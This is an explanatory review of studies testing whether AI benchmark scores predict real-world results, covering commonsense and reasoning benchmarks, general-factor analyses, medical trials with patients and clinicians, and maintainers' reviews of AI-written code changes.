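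| Comparison with people's scores | 32.4% |
| Comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The first figure uses a loose standard, because it includes papers that only argued that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so practice may have improved since.

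### Three ways to compare two tests

Researchers usually start with Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the models on each test, take the difference between each model's two ranks, and add up the squares of these differences to get D. For n models without ties, the correlation is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)). If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the other, then D is 4 and the correlation is 0.8. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse. Because the correlation depends only on order, the models' failure rates on the two tests can differ even when it is 1.

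Two benchmarks may correlate highly only because some models are better at everything. To control for this, researchers predict each model's rank on both benchmarks from its size and its scores on unrelated benchmarks, then correlate the prediction errors. If models that rank higher than predicted on one test of social reasoning also tend to do so on another, the two tests probably share something more specific than general ability.

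The third method is to fit a formula to the scores of some models and use it to predict the scores of others. Models from one developer often resemble each other, so researchers leave a whole family out of the fit and predict its scores. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score, and negative for predictions worse than that.

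### Commonsense tests and their repaired versions

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks: Testing the Predictive Validity of Commonsense Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) applied all three methods to four popular benchmarks. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Social IQA covers people's intentions and reactions, and Physical IQA covers the use of objects. Researchers have made a repaired version of each benchmark by removing faulty items or rewording the questions.

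The study compared these benchmarks with eight smaller tasks that also depend on unstated everyday knowledge. It used 23 open models from six families, released from 2022 to 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model's answer was the option to which it assigned the highest probability, rather than text it wrote.

| Task | Items | What the model must work out | Prediction for unseen families |
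|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | About 192 | What someone wrongly believes | Good (R² = 0.48) |
| TRIP | About 100 | Whether a series of physical events is possible | Good (R² = 0.45) |
| Presupposition | About 201 | What a sentence takes for granted | Modest (R² = 0.24) |
| TimeDial | 60 | How times and events in a dialogue fit together | Some gain |
| Implicature | About 121 | What a sentence implies without stating it | Depends on the scoring measure |
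| Indirect Requests | About 64 | Whether a remark is really a request | Depends on the scoring measure |
| SARC7 | About 100 | What kind of sarcasm a remark contains | Worse than guessing the average |
| CEI | 31 | What a speaker feels | Worse than guessing the average |

The commonsense scores improved the predictions a lot for False Beliefs and TRIP. Without them, predictions from model size and three unrelated benchmarks had an R² of about −0.28 for False Beliefs and 0.04 for TRIP. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that these two tasks are the closest in form to the commonsense benchmarks, since the model has to pick the option that fits a person's belief or a sequence of physical changes. If so, the scores are predictive because the tests are similar in form, and they may not predict performance on work that takes a different form.

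When the researchers controlled for size, family and unrelated benchmarks, no correlation remained statistically significant. Either the commonsense benchmarks mostly measured general ability, or 23 models were too few to show anything more specific. Benchmarks and tasks labelled as belonging to the same area, such as social reasoning, correlated less strongly on average than pairs from different areas.

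A buyer who relied on these benchmarks would often have picked the wrong model. A model's accuracy rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by about six places on average. Two unrelated rankings of 23 models would differ by 7.7 places on average, so the benchmarks predicted rank only somewhat better than chance. Typically, about one of the three best models on a benchmark was also among the three best on a task.

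The repairs did not improve the predictions. Three of the four repaired benchmarks ranked the models much as the originals had. Models had also mostly kept their ranking in earlier tests with paraphrased questions. If a faulty item lowers every model's score about equally, removing it raises all the scores without changing the ranking. WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande, did change the ranking, but it predicted worse. Its correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. Repairs are still useful for measuring failure rates. One agent's failure rate fell by a third after researchers removed the faulty airline tasks from τ-bench.

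Some of the weak results may be due to small test sets. With 31 items, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of nine points, which is large enough to change how models rank. But Presupposition had twice as many items as TRIP and was harder to predict, so test size doesn't fully explain them. The study also included no recent models or reasoning models. However, its models ranged from very weak to fairly strong, which usually makes correlations easier to find.

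### Does "reasoning" name a separate ability?

If reasoning is a distinct ability, model rankings from different reasoning benchmarks should agree more with each other than with rankings from knowledge benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* uses the standard terms "convergent validity" for agreement within an ability and "discriminant validity" for weaker agreement across abilities.

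In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked both on 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They dropped four benchmarks that were saturated and four whose rankings depended on whether models followed an output format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, required a single-word reply, but 52 of its 1,000 sampled questions needed two words, such as "west north". On those questions, 47 of the models scored zero.

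The "reasoning" group included school and competition maths, law-school admission questions, HellaSwag, and tasks such as filling gaps in database records. Model rankings on these benchmarks correlated about as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with each other.

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers then predicted which held-out items a model would get right, once using a single ability score per model for both benchmarks and once using a separate score for each benchmark. They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a solved item gets a higher prediction than a failed one, as in the discrimination score for agents' confidence. The table shows how much AUC improved with separate scores.

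| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate ability scores |
|---|---|
| Two on reasoning | 0.016 |
| Two on knowledge | 0.002 |
| One on reasoning, one on knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two on refusing harmful requests | 0.021 |
| Two on refusing harmless requests | 0.010 |
| One on harmful requests, one on harmless | 0.062 |

Separate scores should help most when two benchmarks measure different abilities. They did for the two kinds of refusal, so the method can detect a real difference. But they helped less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks.

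Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted a high correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared label did. Benchmarks that used a judge model tended to correlate with each other, whatever they were supposed to measure.

A benchmark's label can also be misleading. BBQ is a test of social bias, but models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than on other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

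These results mean that a high place in a leaderboard's "reasoning" column is little evidence that a model reasons better than its general ability would suggest. They don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model, because Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which could hide a smaller difference between the two.

### One factor behind most scores

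When models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on all the others, a single hidden quantity, called a general factor, can explain most of the correlations between scores. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) looked for a general factor in data from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is a model at one reasoning setting. For the main results, Zhu used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

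Every pair of benchmarks had a positive correlation, with an average of 0.79. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Zhu compares this with 72% in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which used a leaderboard of open models, where the factor followed model size. Developers of leading models mostly don't publish sizes, and in the 2026 data the factor followed release date, which explained about half of its variation. A ranking of models released months apart therefore partly reflects which are newer.

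Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid or practical work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two versions of τ-bench. Zhu tested in two ways whether they measure something that exam questions miss, and got opposite results.

In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the four benchmarks form a factor of their own. With each of the twelve benchmarks scaled to a variance of 1, the first component accounted for 9.53 of the total variance of 12 and the second for 0.91. Random data of the same size could produce a second component of up to 1.57, so there was no good evidence of a second factor. The result was the same after Zhu removed the time trend.

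To test whether a more detailed description of a model improves predictions, Zhu hid each of the four work-like benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A model's average score explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically reliable, both overall and for three of the four benchmarks individually.

The two answers are compatible. With 96 configurations, a second factor must be fairly large to be distinguished from chance, while a slight improvement in prediction is easier to detect. The improvement appeared with linear formulas, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. Using three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to work. When Zhu hid one work-like benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors.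 Hiding all four at once would better test whether exam-like benchmarks can predict work-like ones.

### Filling in missing scores

If a few factors explain most scores, researchers should be able to estimate a benchmark result without running the benchmark. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, finding 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores. Their program, BenchPress, estimates the rest from an overall level, adjustments for the model and the benchmark, and a correction based on two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark.

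When the researchers hid half of a model's known scores, the program predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. It ordered pairs of models correctly 83.8% of the time, or 92.1% when their true scores were at least five points apart. Removing all benchmarks of the same category, such as maths, made no detectable difference to the predictions. This fits the finding that labels such as "reasoning" explain little about how benchmarks rank models.

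Some of the other figures understate the prediction error. For newly released models, the researchers report a median error of 4.83 points when five scores are known and 2.57 when ten are known, but they count each known score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 31 scores, the average in the data, and ten are known, the median of all 31 errors is only the sixth smallest of the 21 errors from actual predictions. The reported error would therefore fall as more scores became known, even if the predictions got no better. The result for five chosen benchmarks, a median error of 3.93 points, has the same problem, and the researchers also chose those five using the same data they tested them on.

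An error of 4.6 points is acceptable for deciding which models to try, but large for someone who needs a failure rate. If the program estimated that a model fails 10% of a benchmark's items, an error of that size would put the true rate at about 5% or 15%, and half of the program's errors were larger. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that an estimated score cannot reveal where a model fails, as running the benchmark can.

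### Predicting success item by item

An average score doesn't show which items a model will fail. If a model solves 80% of a maths benchmark, the average implies an 80% chance of success on every item, easy or hard. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict which items a model will fail by describing what each item demands.

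The 18 scales mostly run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and picking out relevant information, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would take to complete it. There is also a separate measure of how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, and its ratings closely matched the consensus of five people on a sample.

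A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, on items whose other demands are no higher. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item's demands on them are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the item demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is 2. For the actual predictions, the researchers trained a program for each of 15 models to estimate the chance of success from an item's ratings.

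| Items to predict | AUC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

Predicting the model's average score for every item would give an AUC of 0.5. The calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted and actual success rates. If the program predicts 90% for a group of items, an error of four points means the model solves 86% or 94% of them.

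A predicted chance of success for each request is more useful to a company than a single score, because the company could send the requests with the lowest chances to a person. But predictions were weakest for new benchmarks, which are the closest of the three cases to a company's own work. They weakened most for reasoning models, partly because the data had too few items hard enough to make strong models fail. The most accurate model in the study was OpenAI's o1, and today's models would probably fail even fewer items. A calibration error of four percentage points would also be larger than the failure rate of a model that fails 3% of requests.

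One possible reason reasoning benchmarks aren't distinct from other benchmarks is that they test more than reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found from the ratings that a set of civil-service exam questions, which its developers presented as a test of logical reasoning, was also considerably demanding on most of the other scales. A model could fail such a question for many reasons, and its total score would not show which.

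### What a general factor hides

A strong general factor makes rankings easy to predict when the models differ a lot. If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.79 means that two models picked at random are in the same order on both tests about 80% of the time. But buyers usually choose from a shortlist, and if the models on it vary only a third as much on the first test as the full set does, the figure drops to roughly 63%, compared with 50% by chance.

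Correlations also can't reveal a failure that all models share, because they depend on differences between models. In one study of altered maths problems, all four models did badly when a problem had an impossible premise. If every model fails such problems equally often, adding them to a benchmark lowers every score but doesn't change the ranking. Correlations can barely reveal a rare failure in one model either. A weakness that affects 1% of items lowers a score by at most one point, which is much less than the typical error in estimating a missing score. Yet it could be serious for a user whose work consists mainly of such items.

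None of these studies measures outcomes from real use. Gevers and Daelemans call their eight tasks "downstream", and Zhu calls the work-like benchmarks "economic", but all are tests with scoring rules. Zhu notes that neither of the study's two tests can show whether the scores predict performance on actual professional tasks. To find out, researchers have to compare the scores with what happens when people use the models, for example when clinicians use them with patients.

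## Benchmark scores and results with patients and clinicians

A model that does well on a medical exam can still do badly in practice. It may make errors of its own, real cases may be unlike exam questions, or the person using it may leave out a symptom or overlook good advice. Medical studies also differ in whether they measure the model's own answers, the decisions people make with its help, or what happens to patients afterwards.

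### Exam questions matched to hospital notes

MedQA is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. Each question describes a patient and asks, for example, for the diagnosis. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) tested MedQA's criterion validity on hospital records. They used questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they found ten doctors' notes at a large academic medical centre that mentioned that drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan", and tested whether models could reach the decision in the record.

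The paper's main measure, α, is a conditional accuracy, the share of real cases a model got right among those whose matching exam question it answered correctly. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three and does not appear in the paper. Accuracy on all real cases is the average of accuracy after right and after wrong exam answers, weighted by how often each occurs. For Biomerge, 0.36 = 0.57 × 0.49 + 0.43 × x, so x, the accuracy after wrong exam answers, is about 0.19.

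| Model | MedQA | All real cases | Real cases after a right exam answer (α) | Real cases after a wrong exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | about 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | about 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | about 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | about 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | about 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | about 39% |
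| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | about 11% |

The exam was a poor guide to both the models' failure rates and their ranking. Even on cases that matched a question they had answered correctly, the models failed 44% to 71% of the time. The rank correlation between accuracy on the exam and accuracy on the cases is about zero across these seven models, although Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the two accuracies as modest.

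They also conclude that a right exam answer is weak evidence of success on similar real cases, because α is only slightly higher than accuracy on all real cases. But those cases include the ones that count towards α, which narrows the difference. For four of the seven models, α is at least two and a half times the figure in the last column. These models' exam results did indicate which topics they could handle, although the results greatly overstated how well. A low α can simply mean that the real cases are harder.

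The study has several weaknesses, including its use of old models. A note that mentions a drug may concern a patient who has taken it for years, so it may have little in common with the matching exam question, and Alaa and colleagues accept that there may be better ways to match cases. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes, which makes its 28% result hard to interpret. The notes also came without answer options and contained many more medical concepts than the exam questions, often irrelevant ones. So although the experiment tests the model alone, its results mix the model's errors with the effect of a different format.

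### Changing the exam questions

Alaa and colleagues also added answer options to MedQA's questions, and every model's score fell. Part of such a fall comes from fewer lucky guesses. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 62.5% with four options and 55% with ten. For a model that knows 80% of the answers, the score falls only from 85% to 82%. The weaker model loses more, but its original score already showed that it was weaker.

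An altered exam would be more useful if a model's drop in score on it predicted results in practice better than the ordinary score does. Alaa and colleagues had both kinds of data, but they don't report whether the models whose scores dropped most with the extra options also did worst on the hospital notes. With seven models, they could have distinguished only a very strong relation from chance.

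*Medical AI fails at real-world clinical reasoning* (Yesil Science, 2026) describes a newer benchmark in which researchers tested 20 models on 1,245 real cases from orthopaedics and sports medicine. The best models scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions but only about 60% on open-ended tasks that combined text and images. Some models seemed to guess what an X-ray showed from the patient's written chart. The drop doesn't prove Yesil Science's claim that models memorize patterns instead of reasoning, because the harder tasks also removed the answer options, added images and asked for different things. It is a reason not to use the multiple-choice score to judge models for work that involves images.

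### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 1,298 UK adults that measured what people achieve with a model's help. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) Each participant read one or two of ten fictional scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined having the symptoms at home. They then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they based that choice on.

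Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 answers from each group. The control group could use whatever they normally would, and they mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The models also did the task alone, with the full text of each scenario.

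| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer names one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

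Participants with a model were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action. They were worse at naming a relevant condition, with the control group's odds of doing so 1.76 times as high as theirs.

Information was lost both from participant to model and from model to participant. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in 69% when a participant described it. The rate was at least another 34 points lower in the participants' own answers.

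Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how the model could respond. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

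The models also made good advice hard to recognize. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

The fall from 95% to under 34.5% probably overstates how much the conversation reduced accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that lists five conditions has more chances to be right than participants, who named only 1.33 on average.

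The course of action is a fairer comparison, because the models and the participants had to choose from the same five options. Average accuracy fell from 56% for the models alone to under 44.2% for participants using them. The models alone chose wrongly 44% of the time even when given all the facts, so better communication alone would not have made them reliable. But the scoring was strict, because choosing an urgent appointment instead of a routine one counted as a failure.

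The trial tested users and models together, but it didn't measure patients' outcomes. The participants weren't ill or frightened, and the scenarios described common conditions. The models date from 2024, and users may get better questions from newer ones. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, which discusses this trial among other research, advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or for deciding how urgently they need care. In the trial, though, participants who used chatbots judged urgency no worse than the control group, who used their usual sources.

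### Did exams or simulated patients predict the result?

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted the users' poor results. They selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios, compared each model's score on them with its users' scores, and found the two largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

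Some of the lack of correlation could be noise, because the number of exam questions per scenario ranged from six for tinnitus to 40 for pneumonia. With six questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 16 points. The comparison is also between scenarios, and three models are too few to show whether the exam ranks models correctly for use by the public. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions on its own and the best in conversation, though its lead in conversation is within the margin of error.

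The other test replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient without medical knowledge and consulted each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, much better than the human participants. They also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

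The simulation did not identify the scenarios that people found difficult either. In scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher on choosing a course of action, real participants scored only two to three points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated. Benchmarks outside medicine, such as τ-bench, also use a language model to play the customer. If the simulated customer describes every problem clearly, the benchmark doesn't test how an agent handles people who describe their problems poorly.

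### An assistant for clinicians in Kenya

GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial, gave better results in a tool for trained staff. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of the tool, AI Consult, at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, provide most of the care there. The tool checks the patient's record each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medication. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

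The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where about half of the clinicians had the tool. Independent doctors checked the notes from some of the visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that the reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of the visits without the tool, and a treatment error in more than half.

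These results measure how clinicians performed with the model, as judged from their written notes. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors. A tool that reminds clinicians to record more will make their notes look better even when the care is the same, so some of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care. With GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of the doctors, the reductions were larger, such as 22% for treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, both took part in the study.

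A randomized trial in the same network measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, accepted by *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment failure if, for example, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had suffered from a missed diagnosis.

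Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the other. If patients at that clinic tended to do worse whoever treated them, this imbalance would raise the tool group's raw failure rate relative to the other group's.

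The trial could have missed a benefit to patients from fewer errors. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. A reduction of 15%, similar to the earlier study's reduction in errors, would lower the rate only to 1.7%. Under the trial's own statistical assumptions, detecting that would take about 95,000 patients. Most errors in primary care do no visible harm within two weeks. If the tool prevents a treatment error in 7% of visits, and one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure, it would prevent between three and four failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more, which includes an effect of that size.

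The trial also gives a failure rate for a model in real use, which is rare. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 42 of them (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. That figure excludes problems the tool missed. Trained staff, too, often failed to act on good advice. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered their decision unjustified in 71.6%.

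### Harder cases without a user

Recent studies of diagnosis report strong results, but they test the model without a patient or clinician using it. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarizes a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 did better than doctors on a range of tasks, including real emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) gives an example of what such a system might do. A patient with a blood clot in the lungs improves, then gets worse, and the medical team suspects the medication isn't working. The model finds a history of lupus in the records and correctly suggests that the disease has inflamed the heart.

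Newer models evidently handle real records better than the older ones in Alaa and colleagues' study did, but a model can do well on one part of diagnosis and less well on another. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that models in another study were accurate at the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possibilities to consider. A patient who has just noticed a symptom needs that list, whereas an exam question usually gives enough facts to settle on one answer.

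Microsoft's benchmark is closer to a real consultation because the model has to ask for the facts. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the model or doctor asks questions, orders tests and revises the diagnosis step by step. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, adds software that coordinates a language model's work. In that early version, the software raised the accuracy of models from several developers by an average of 11 points, so MAI-DxO's scores measure the whole system and not the model alone.

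EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports results that *Science* published in October. On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Microsoft's system found the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Doctors found it 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

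Access to references alone cut the system's advantage from 3.8 times the doctors' accuracy to 2.3 times. The doctors also worked alone, without specialist colleagues, so their 47% doesn't mean that emergency departments misdiagnose half of their patients. Likewise, the system's 20% failure rate on those cases isn't an estimate of its failure rate in a hospital, because the benchmark tests the model in a simulation that supplies any findings it requests. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system themselves and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors. That would test how well the system gets facts from patients, but not how patients interpret its answers, where the larger loss occurred in the Oxford trial.

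### Telling the three causes apart

To separate the causes of a gap, researchers need to change one thing at a time. They can find the model's own errors by giving it complete and clear information about each case, as in the Oxford trial's test of the models alone. They can find the effect of unrealistic questions by presenting the same cases both as tidy summaries and as the original notes, with the same answer format. Alaa and colleagues changed the patients, the text and the format together, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to their gap. Researchers can find the effect of communication by having people use the model on cases it has already tried alone.

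Bean and colleagues cite two studies of professionals. Radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system than without it, and doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the people using it. A hospital could therefore buy a more accurate model and see little improvement, because its staff would still have to recognize when the model was right.

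The causes also interact, so their effects can't be added up. A model that asks about a missing symptom can make up for a patient's vague description, and a clinician who knows the patient can catch a model's mistake. AI Consult avoids one source of loss by reading the record itself, so nobody has to decide what to tell it. That may partly explain why GPT-4o helped clinicians in Nairobi but not the public in the UK, although the two groups also differed in their training and tasks.

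## Benchmark scores and results in software, office work and public information

Benchmarks are easier to check against real results in software than in medicine. Open-source projects publish every proposed change to their code (a pull request) and record whether maintainers merged it. Office work leaves fewer public records, so researchers ask experts to judge finished work. For public information, journalists ask chatbots questions and check the answers.

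### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. According to the research organization Epoch AI, the model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix. The model writes a change, and software then runs two sets of tests. One set should pass only if the change solves the problem, and the other checks that everything else still works.

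Maintainers look for more than passing tests. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff read 15 of its changes and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four. With a sample this small, finding none of the four ready to merge is compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 53% for changes that pass the tests.

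METR (2026) then ran a larger study. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes by five models and 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, without being told which changes came from a model. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted therefore scores 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. Some rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions, which is a real problem for the project but not necessarily a reasoning failure.

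The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good change from a model as a good one from a person. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments. The result is therefore best read as a failure rate for first drafts. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

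The tests also ranked the models incorrectly. For each model, the table shows how many changes passed the tests and went to maintainers, out of 95 tasks. The last two columns show the model's 50% time horizon, measured in human working time.

| Model | Changes that passed | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
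| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but joint last on the time horizon based on maintainers' judgments. The horizon estimates are rough because the tasks vary little in length, but METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the models' horizons. The reasons for rejection also support GPT-5's lower ranking, since its code quality was much worse than that of the Claude models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, test results improved while the share of acceptable changes stayed almost the same. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

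Tests can also reject valid solutions because, as OpenAI points out, developers often write them to check one particular solution. METR found little sign of this in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and would have accepted a change for only one task.

### Merges in real projects

Agents' record in real projects looks better than METR's results. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that maintainers merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. The rate ranged from 83% for OpenAI's Codex to 43% for Copilot, with Claude Code at 59%. These figures don't rank the agents' abilities, because developers choose which jobs to give each agent and may throw away bad attempts before anyone else sees them.

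Merge rates also depend on the project. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines code that sets up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of changes from "silent" agents, whose involvement the pull request did not disclose, and 78.9% of changes from humans. But within the same project, after adjusting for size, tool and month, the agents' rate was four percentage points lower than the human rate. The agents had evidently done more of their work in projects that accept most changes.

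Reviewers may also hold AI code to a different standard. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked people to rate how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed its automatic checks. For changes that tidy up code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated AI-written code lower than human code and 21 rated it higher. Merge rates could therefore understate the quality of agents' work. But maintainers also merge changes that don't achieve their purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that nine of 30 merged changes meant to make programs faster brought no significant gain or made them slower.

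### Does a better score save developers time?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial for METR in which allowing developers to use AI increased the time they took on tasks by 19%. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

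The slowdown surprised many experts, because the leading models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. A simple calculation makes it less surprising. Suppose a developer needs an hour to do a task by hand, and half an hour to instruct an agent and check its work. If the developer has to do the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the agent saves time on average only if it succeeds in more than half of cases. If maintainers would accept about half of the changes that pass the tests, a score of 50% means a success rate of roughly 25%, which is well below that threshold. If instructing and checking took only ten minutes, the agent would save time at any success rate above one in six.

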